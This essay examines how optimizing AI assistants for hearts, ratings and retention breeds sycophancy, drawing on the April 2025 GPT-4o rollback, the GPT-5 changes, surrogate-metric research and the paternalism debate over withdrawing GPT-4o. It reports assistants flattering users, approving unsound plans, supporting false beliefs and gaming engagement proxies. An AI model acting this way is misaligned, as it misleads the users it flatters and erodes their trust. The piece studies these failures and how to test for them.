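Han and colleagues call hearts a solid proxy for user satisfaction and recommend using the reward model's score, along with checks on helpfulness, facts and safety, to decide which versions to release. The correlation of 0.95 is between predicted and actual hearts, neither of which measures help, so it doesn't show that the reward model measures quality. If users gave a heart to every reply with an exclamation mark and to no others, a program that looked for exclamation marks would predict hearts perfectly.

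The predictions of hearts held up fairly well even under training. The two trained versions had predicted scores 18% and 33% higher than the original's, and their live heart rates were 9.7% and 28% higher. Han and colleagues had generally found hearts and helpfulness positively correlated, but the more they trained for hearts, the further the helpfulness score fell, as Goodhart's law predicts. This could happen even if lovable replies aren't inherently unhelpful, because training for hearts may leave less room for improving answers.

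The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though users give hearts to answers they believe are correct. The researchers therefore expected the model to be useful only for tone and style.

The helpfulness score is only a prediction of what expert annotators prefer. Han and colleagues note that experts who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, and an annotator may undervalue the warmth that a lonely person came for. The true loss in helpfulness may therefore be smaller than the measured loss. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but they report no retention figures for the trained versions, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts came with higher retention.

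They suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. A goodbye would then earn reward when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days had been subject to both training and selection pressure. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favor agreeable answers, as the experiments on personal advice suggest. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

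Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI then chose the version to launch. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

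By OpenAI's account, there was little evidence against the update at the time. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update did generally well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy. (Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.) OpenAI released the update because it gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few testers' impressions.

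OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The users in the A/B test had liked HH, yet the most vocal users hated it as soon as it was public. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The reactions probably differed because people in a test see only their own conversations. Someone whose plan gets warm praise may think the plan is good, but when thousands of people post the praise they got, everyone can see that bad plans get it too.

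The assistant was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI went back to a version from late March because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that included the March version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, so if each update is slightly more flattering than the one before, no single test will show how far the assistant has drifted.

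*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces the problem back to before GPT-4o's release in May 2024. ChatGPT regularly shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of these choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose so much that one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump.

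This comes closer than the Meta study to showing that training on users' choices can raise return visits without making a model more capable. It isn't proof, because the daily figures didn't come from a randomized comparison, and GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which must have attracted some people. Science and reasoning scores also don't measure much of what makes an assistant useful for tasks like drafting an e-mail. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates.

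### Less flattery and less satisfaction

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August 2025 it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. But long-term satisfaction, like long-term retention, may partly reflect attachment.

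OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in GPT-5, released that month. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

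Goodhart's law can also apply to a sycophancy score, because a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring system detects. It is reassuring that the results from live conversations were at least as good as those from the fixed test. But if OpenAI used a similar scoring system for both, both would miss the same kinds of flattery.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction. It says the changes to GPT-5 also brought other measurable gains, but gives no figure for satisfaction. The admission matters because OpenAI has a commercial reason to say that users are just as satisfied with a less sycophantic assistant. If satisfaction falls when an assistant flatters users less, then some of their earlier satisfaction came from the flattery.

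Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Schechner and colleagues report that one user told Altman the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of its success. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* says that the model would use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Whether that is right depends on how the tests treat small compliments, since a model that says "good question" to everyone will praise some bad questions.

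The pressure to raise use continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The same announcement linked to the goal of 5% more daily users. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. The users who protested were therefore a small minority. But the share must have been higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o less often than daily and those who had stopped using it because it was no longer the default.

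### Whether A/B tests favor retention over help

A company that never trains on engagement may still end up optimizing for it through its launch decisions. An update meant to fix one problem usually changes other behavior as well. If the company launches only the updates that raise retention, changes that bring people back will accumulate, even if nobody intends it. Some of those changes will be better answers. Others may be flattery, needless follow-up questions, or saying "I don't know" less often, since that answer might send users to a rival.

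Retention is only one of several conditions an update has to meet. HH, for example, had to score well on intelligence and safety before any user saw it. To see how much such conditions improve the results, suppose that each of 20 proposed updates changes help and flattery independently and at random, by about a point either way (a standard deviation of 1), and that retention responds equally to both. The table shows the expected results under three launch rules.

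| The company launches an update if | Updates launched | Total change in help | Total change in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rises | 10 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Retention rises and help doesn't fall | 7.5 | +6.8 | +2.8 |
| Retention rises, help doesn't fall and flattery doesn't rise | 2.5 | +2.8 | −1.2 |

Selecting updates on retention alone makes an assistant more helpful, but flattery grows just as fast. Also checking whether each update makes the assistant more helpful halves the growth in flattery and leads to more help overall, because the check blocks updates that were popular only for their flattery. To stop flattery from growing, the company has to test for it directly, and it then launches far fewer updates. A company under pressure from rivals may not want to launch so few.

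The calculation also assumes that the company can measure help and flattery without error. In April 2025, OpenAI's other conditions did not cover sycophancy, so they offered little protection against it. How much such conditions protect users depends on whether they cover the specific ways an assistant can get users to return without helping them.

Competition sets another limit, because an assistant that charms people but can't do the work will lose them. In the months after the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI struggled to keep subscribers and missed several sales targets as Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). But programmers can see whether their code runs, and businesses can compare suppliers. The man who walked out of his sister's birthday dinner has no comparable reason to switch,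 and if he did switch, the rival company might have chosen its assistant with the same kind of test.

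## How to test whether a metric tracks help

To avoid choosing a flattering assistant by accident, a company has to check whether the metric in its test rises when users get more help. Medical researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so they often measure a surrogate instead, such as tumor size.

A surrogate can be closely linked to an outcome and still mislead people about a treatment. Irregular heartbeats go with a higher risk of dying from heart disease, so drugs that suppressed them looked likely to save lives, and these drugs reached the market. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a later trial that randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo. The trial ended early, after ten months on average, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures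 of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the same case to explain the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The plain chatbot in the Turkish schools, which raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, is probably another example.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

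In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate: once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. For an assistant, two similar users who return equally often should benefit equally on average, whichever version they use. Practice scores failed the criterion in Turkey, because students who had used the chatbot learned less than students with the same practice score who had not. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the criterion as a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

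One way to come closer to it is to combine several surrogates, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do. Their method needs two sets of data. In the experiment, the company knows which version each user had and the user's surrogate results S, but not the outcome. In older records, it knows the surrogates and the outcome. From those records it estimates μ(s, x), the average outcome among people with surrogate results s and background characteristics x. It then uses μ to predict an outcome for everyone in the experiment and compares the two versions:

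Estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with the new version − average μ(S, X) with the old version

Suppose that among students without AI, each extra point in practice was associated with an extra half point in the exam (an invented figure). The Turkish chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points, so the index would predict a gain of about 7 points in the exam, but exam scores fell by 5.4 points.

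The method assumes that the company assigned the versions at random, that the surrogates meet Prentice's criterion, and that the surrogates relate to the outcome in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold, so somebody has to measure the real outcome at least some of the time.

"The Surrogate Index" tests whether early results can predict the long-term effect of a job-training program in California. Using only the first six quarters of data from one site, and the link between early and later results at three others, its estimate came close to the program's actual effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the nine-year data. This is good evidence that six quarters are enough for that kind of program, and the paper suggests building a library of indices that have passed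 such tests.

Return visits could fail to track an assistant's helpfulness in several ways. Flattery may make people less willing to apologize without changing how often they come back. People with a lot of free time may both use an assistant more and feel better, so use and well-being would be correlated in past data even if use did nothing for them. The company may also find a new way to raise the metric. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a company that notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

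### The steps of a test

1. Name the outcome before looking at the data.
2. Randomly assign users to versions of the assistant.
3. Measure the metric and the outcome in both groups.
4. Check whether the two have moved together across many past changes, separately for each kind of task and user.
5. Optimize the assistant for the metric, then repeat the comparison.

The right outcome to measure depends on the task. It might be whether code still works after a month, how a student does in an exam, whether someone regrets following personal advice, or how a lonely person feels after three months. A company that chooses the outcome after seeing the results can usually find one that improved.

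The groups also have to use the assistant over the same period. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. Some had a version that used personal information about them, and others had one that did not. How useful people found the assistant and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated use, not with the version. A company that compared only day 5 with day 1 would have credited the personalized version with changes that happened anyway.

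Companies often carry out the second step without naming a real outcome. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers tested changes meant to make a chatbot more engaging, typically giving each version 10% of traffic. The developers judged success mainly by the breadth and depth of engagement. They measured depth only among people who used the chatbot, so it could rise because light users left.

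### Four ways to measure the outcome

If someone other than the user can check the result of a task, the company should check it. This is easy for code and harder for an exam. Users' ratings are a poor substitute. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through manual tasks. The correlation between how far people got and how they rated the assistant was only 0.26. Ratings clustered at one and five stars, which suggests that people mostly rated the assistant when they were delighted or annoyed.

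A check can also reveal misplaced trust. At the end of their study, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to suggest new uses for a household item and led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The researchers then counted how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted. This check doesn't rely on people noticing that they trust the assistant too much, but people may trust an assistant differently in an artificial task than when it gives them advice about a marriage.

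Asking users again after some days is also fairly cheap, and it gives consequences time to appear. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had just set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than a control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later the difference was 0.32. The chatbot may still have been useful, but the first rating greatly overstated its lasting advantage.

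Asking people again later can also show that they followed advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice had no significant lasting effect on well-being compared with a casual chat. The researchers asked about both two weeks after the conversation, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

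A drawback of surveys is that many people don't answer them. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' year-long study completed the second survey, and the researchers had to adjust for differences between those who did and those who didn't.

Regret has a more serious bias, because people can only regret a mistake they have noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify conversations with Claude, including over 500,000 that users had rated. Where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's support, thumbs-up were more common than average. Most such users expressed no regret, even after acting on the belief. Where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them, thumbs-up were much less common, and some users wrote things like "it wasn't me". Regret is therefore good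 evidence of harm, but its absence is weak evidence that the advice was good.

In a blind expert review, specialists judge answers without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. Their time is expensive, and the most important conversations are often the most private, but specialists can catch faults that users enjoy. Akbulut and colleagues read conversations from a 119-person pilot, saw that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, and rewrote its instructions before the main study.

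Experts may share some of the users' tastes, though. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from AI models with top-voted advice from Reddit. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Its advice may have been better, or its warmth may have appealed to the experts too. Experts also see only the user's account of a quarrel, so they can't tell whether the brother was right to leave his sister's birthday dinner.

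Withdrawing access is the most direct way to find out how people do without the assistant. It is expensive, and the people who value the assistant most may refuse to take part, as they probably did in the trial that blocked assistants for 625 ChatGPT users. It measures the effect of having an assistant, so it can't by itself show which of two versions is better. An exam also takes the assistant away briefly, which is a suitable test for a student but not for a programmer who will always have the assistant.

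### Comparing past changes

The company can compare how each past change to the assistant affected a metric and an outcome. Meta's correlation of 0.95 across ten versions doesn't show that a metric tracks help, because it included no measure of help.

Chance can also create a false link. If the group given the new version happens to include more enthusiastic people, both its metric and its outcome will look better even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the same link appears in fake experiments made by shuffling the group labels. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment at random, then measure the effect on the metric in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

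*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a metric was in the short term, the less it reflected long-term changes, so the metric that responds fastest may be a poor choice. If a large test measures both the metric and the outcome, a company can use both. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes a weighted average of the test's effects on the two, with weights based on how those effects moved together in past tests.

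Early use seems to predict later use. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that conclusions based on 14 days of data matched those after 63 days about 95% of the time. But agreement will be high if most changes have no detectable effect at either point. Among changes with a clear gain after 63 days, the early data identified only 65–79%. The 63-day outcome was itself a business metric, so the study doesn't show that the changes made users better off.

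The experts at Sigerson's workshop agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but that changes to content quality are among the exceptions. Facebook reduced its use of quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks, but higher after three months. In both cases, a short test would have favored the version that people used less in the long run.

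Making an assistant more candid is probably more like these changes than like moving a button. The workshop's experts generally agreed that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment, so changes to tone need their own check. Suppose 35 of a company's last 40 changes made answers more accurate and raised both retention and help, while the other five made the assistant more flattering and raised retention but reduced help. The overall correlation could still be high, but the company would misjudge its next change to tone if it relied on retention. Similarly, a link that holds among programmers may fail among students. Many companies already have too few long experiments, and dividing the data this way leaves even fewer in each category.

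### Testing again after optimization

A metric that passes all of these checks may still fail once the company trains the assistant to raise it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings the customer gave after finding out how the purchase had turned out.

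The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two versions. Each person had to find a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought had the feature, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the product. The benefit score in the table is −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

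| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions received almost the same immediate ratings, although one left shoppers much worse off. Both were rated with the same question on the same scale, and higher immediate ratings went with greater benefit among people who used the version trained on later ratings, but there was no significant link among those who used the other version. The purchases were imaginary and the model is old, so the effect may be smaller or larger in practice.

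### What a win in a preference test shows

A developer who has only a preference test can still work out how far to trust it. Suppose users compare new versions of an assistant with the current one on personal advice. In this invented example, a flattering version would win 70% of such tests and a candid one 30%. If the developer thought the two equally likely beforehand, a win should raise the probability of flattery to 70%:

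0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7

The probability that a winning version flatters also depends on how common flattery is among new versions. If one in ten flatters, a win raises the probability from 10% to about 21%.

For coding, a candid version may instead be more likely to win than a flattering one, because users can see whether the program works. Suppose a candid version would win 70% of coding tests and a flattering one 30% (these figures are also invented). If a version was equally likely to be candid or flattering before the test, a win raises the probability that it is candid to 70%.

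Separate results for the two kinds of task are more useful than a pooled result. If the company pools them equally, flattering and candid versions may win about equally often, in which case a win would not help the company tell which version it has. If the two results are otherwise independent, a flattering version would win on advice and lose on coding 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and a candid one would do so 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Seeing that pattern would therefore raise the probability that the version is flattering from 50% to 84%.

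Real versions are rarely purely flattering or purely candid, but a company could estimate these percentages by building several versions of each kind and counting how often each kind wins.

### What a two-week pilot can establish

A two-week pilot with random assignment can show whether a new version changes how often people return during those weeks. It can also show whether the assistant's code runs and whether people still think well of its advice a week later. If the company has tested its forecasts on similar changes, it can use the pilot to forecast three-month retention. Two weeks is too short to show whether users will lose touch with friends or how well students will do months later.

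A pilot can also miss rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Suppose the rate with the old version is one in 1,000 and the pilot covers 10,000 conversations with each version. The company would expect about ten cases with the old version. If the new version made them 50% more common, it would produce about 15, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

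To learn about an assistant's character, the company therefore has to create revealing situations on purpose. For example, testers can:

- insist on a wrong answer and see whether the assistant gives in
- ask for a product with a feature that none of the available products has
- describe the same quarrel from each person's side
- present sound and unsound plans with equal enthusiasm

*Position* calls for tests that distinguish emotional support from endorsing the user's beliefs, and for comparing how often assistants agree or disagree with different groups of users.

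Counting disagreements isn't enough, because an assistant that objected to everything would get the best score. If testers presented 100 sound plans and 100 unsound ones, a flattering assistant might approve 95 of the sound plans and 85 of the unsound ones, a contrarian one 15 and 5, and a candid one 90 and 10. Users can learn much more from the candid assistant's judgment because it depends heavily on whether the plan is sound.

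The tests should also resemble the assistant's actual work. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, training on immediate ratings raised the score of Liang and colleagues' model only from 0.685 to 0.700. That result alone would have given little sign of the problem with the shopping advice. The company should keep some tests out of training, so that the assistant can't learn to pass them without becoming more candid elsewhere.

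In a last invented example, 90% of candid versions and 20% of flattering ones pass a direct test of disagreement. A version that won the preference test on personal advice had a 70% chance of being flattering. That chance rises to 95% if the version fails the direct test and falls to 34% if it passes, which is still too high for the developer to conclude from one test that the assistant is candid.

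## When overriding what users choose is paternalistic

Suppose a company's tests show convincingly that a new version of its assistant flatters people, and that users prefer it anyway. The company could decide, for their sake, not to launch it. Some of those users would say the company has no right to decide what is good for them.

The complaint that overriding users' choices is paternalistic is about who gets to decide. A person's choice of assistant may be theirs to make even if it is poor evidence of what benefits them. This complaint is separate from the argument that users return to what helps them, which treats their choices as evidence and weakens when they have few alternatives or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

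### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict what an adult does only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments behind this rule. The first is utilitarian and holds that interference tends to do more harm than good, largely because people know their own interests better than outsiders do. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against interfering. The second rests on the value of choosing for oneself, which doesn't depend on choosing well. Evidence that users misjudge flattering advice weakens only the utilitarian argument.

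Dworkin also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, which suggests a definition. A person or organization acts paternalistically toward someone if the act:

- interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy
- lacks that person's consent
- has no motive except the belief that it will improve that person's welfare or promote their interests or values

By this definition, a company is not paternalistic if it declines to treat engagement as proof of benefit. It can see retention rise and remain unsure whether the assistant helps without taking anything away from anyone.

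Changing or withdrawing an assistant that people want can meet all three conditions. It is less clear whether refusing to launch one does. Dworkin describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is debatable whether the father has interfered with anything. Users have no claim to an unreleased version either. They have a stronger complaint when a company removes a version they have organized their work around.

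An assistant isn't paternalistic just because it disagrees with a user. If it advises a man who walked out of his sister's birthday dinner to phone her, he can ignore the advice. He would have better grounds for complaint if it exaggerated his sister's distress to get him to call.

### Correcting means and replacing ends

Soft paternalists accept interference only when a person may not be acting knowingly and voluntarily. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, they would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Joel Feinberg defended the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986). In *Paternalism* (1998), Arneson likewise judges interference by whether the person's choice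 was substantially voluntary.

A company can usually warn users about its assistant. If users believe the assistant gives independent opinions, the company can tell them that the assistant tends to agree with everyone. A soft paternalist would have to respect the choice of a user who understands this and still wants the assistant.

Philosophers also distinguish between correcting people's means and replacing their ends. A weak paternalist would stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man believed he would float to the ground, but not if he was jumping because he thought it important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist might stop him in both cases. If the brother wants to make up with his sister, advice to phone her corrects his means. If he has thought about it and would rather have someone on his side, an assistant that keeps steering him toward an apology serves its developer's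 ends instead of his.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, makes a related distinction between judging people mistaken by their own standards, including those of their "ideal" self, and judging them mistaken by someone else's. Helpfulness, defined as what the user would want on reflection, relies on the user's own standards. But a company can't observe what users would want on reflection, so it has to guess, and its guess may just be what the company approves of. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. In an adult's private life the individual has the best claim, so a company should ask users what they want before guessing.

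*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) warns that asking users may not be enough, because people who have gradually handed their judgment over to an assistant may be fully satisfied. That is possible, but if we disregard satisfaction entirely, no user could show that they had chosen freely. It is more useful to ask, as the paper does, whether a person had real alternatives when deciding, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

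It may also be reasonable for people to be content with an assistant that makes their decisions. Users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that risked undermining their judgment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may expose a weakness of training on short-term preferences or reflect a robust human desire to defer. A parent who is tired of planning dinners, for example, might happily hand the job over for good.

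### Nudges and their critics

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a milder approach called libertarian paternalism. It changes how people encounter their options without removing any or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. A cafeteria might put the healthy food at eye level, or an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan they can easily leave. Thaler and Sunstein call such a change a nudge. They intend nudges to serve people's own goals, and they argue that some influence is unavoidable because a cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow. Similarly, an assistant must have some default tone.

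Dworkin doubts that nudging is paternalism in the usual sense, since a nudge need not interfere with anyone's liberty. He thinks "benevolence" would describe it just as well. Critics also object that people often don't know someone is nudging them, and that many nudges exploit poor reasoning, such as the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place, and may reinforce it. Some nudges also look manipulative, although philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

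A company can answer the objection about secrecy by saying what it is doing and why. Disclosure need not make a nudge less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default worked just as well when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually influence decisions.

### Break reminders and break-up advice

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a message during long sessions that asked whether it was a good time for a break. They could click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The company said it wanted to keep people in control of their time. This is a fairly open nudge, and one click dismisses it. Someone in the middle of a long piece of work may still find it patronizing, because session length doesn't distinguish them from someone chatting in bed at 1 a.m. who wishes they could stop. A setting to turn the reminders off would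 meet most of that complaint. (The button for stopping doubles as a compliment, so clicks on it would be poor evidence that the session helped.)

OpenAI also said that when a user asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give an answer. The company called this "guiding—not deciding". The user asked for a verdict, so withholding one overrides a stated preference.

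Whether withholding an opinion is paternalistic depends on the reason. An assistant that has heard only one side of a relationship may have no opinion worth giving, and then it is honest to say so. The decision also affects the boyfriend. But suppose the user describes a partner who hits her and controls her money. If the assistant has good grounds to think she should leave, and withholds that opinion because she ought to work it out for herself, it is treating her like a pupil and may also put her in danger.

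*Position* proposes letting users choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. Users would therefore be opting in to candor. The paper concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people, and calls for audits of both.

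### Warmth that users can adjust

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, describes the company's default for ChatGPT as warm and thoughtful, without seeking emotional bonds with the user. The assistant should not have a fictional backstory or a fear of "death", because these would invite unhealthy dependence. Users can change some of its manner by picking a base style, such as Friendly, and adjusting warmth and enthusiasm separately.

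This is close to what Thaler and Sunstein recommend, and anti-paternalists have little to object to in it. The default still matters because people often leave settings alone, and because signs of attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Letting users adjust an assistant's warmth is easier to defend than letting them adjust its candor. Users can notice extra warmth in every reply, but if they had turned down the candor, they would have to remember that they had asked for praise whenever the assistant praised a business plan. Refusing to offer a candor setting overrides what a few well-informed users would choose, but only slightly, because they can still ask for encouragement when they want it.

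### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing the choice as well as the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 13% described depending on it as a tool. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches a child's plate away and says, "I know what you want!"

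Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Objecting to OpenAI's decision was therefore at least partly separate from missing GPT-4o. The evidence is limited, since only 381 accounts wrote the posts, and people who complain about lost choice will naturally use the language of rights.

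Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and used an AI model to sort 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count under two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
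| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a shared history | 11.4% |

Campaigners wrote these posts, so the percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general. But almost three in ten of the posts gave a reason that would still hold even if GPT-4o hadn't benefited its users.

OpenAI gave mostly practical reasons for the final withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that few people still chose the model, that newer models offered adjustable warmth, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. If those were its only reasons, the withdrawal wasn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because OpenAI didn't do it for the good of GPT-4o's users, though it could still have been unfair to them. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, since it had earlier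 presented a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Dworkin leaves open whether an act with mixed motives counts as paternalism.

Campaigners against the withdrawal of GPT-4o argue partly that the model benefits its users. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes it as an accessibility aid for neurodivergent people and rejects talk of addiction. In the movement's own survey of 604 people, 47% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that their therapists viewed it positively. People who answer a campaign's survey are unlikely to be typical, and the therapists weren't surveyed themselves. Still, Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o for these users' own good, the burden would have been on the company to show that they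 were worse off with it.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, which the movement considers a breach of an earlier promise to give plenty of warning. The withdrawal made GPT-4o harder to reach but did not remove it completely. Developers could still use an older version, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to rebuild it for themselves. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped an official replacement, GPT-5.1, but withdrew that model from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

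A change OpenAI made between the two removals fits the definition of paternalism better. In September 2025 Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced the system earlier that month, but ChatGPT overrode the user's choice without asking, apparently to protect them.

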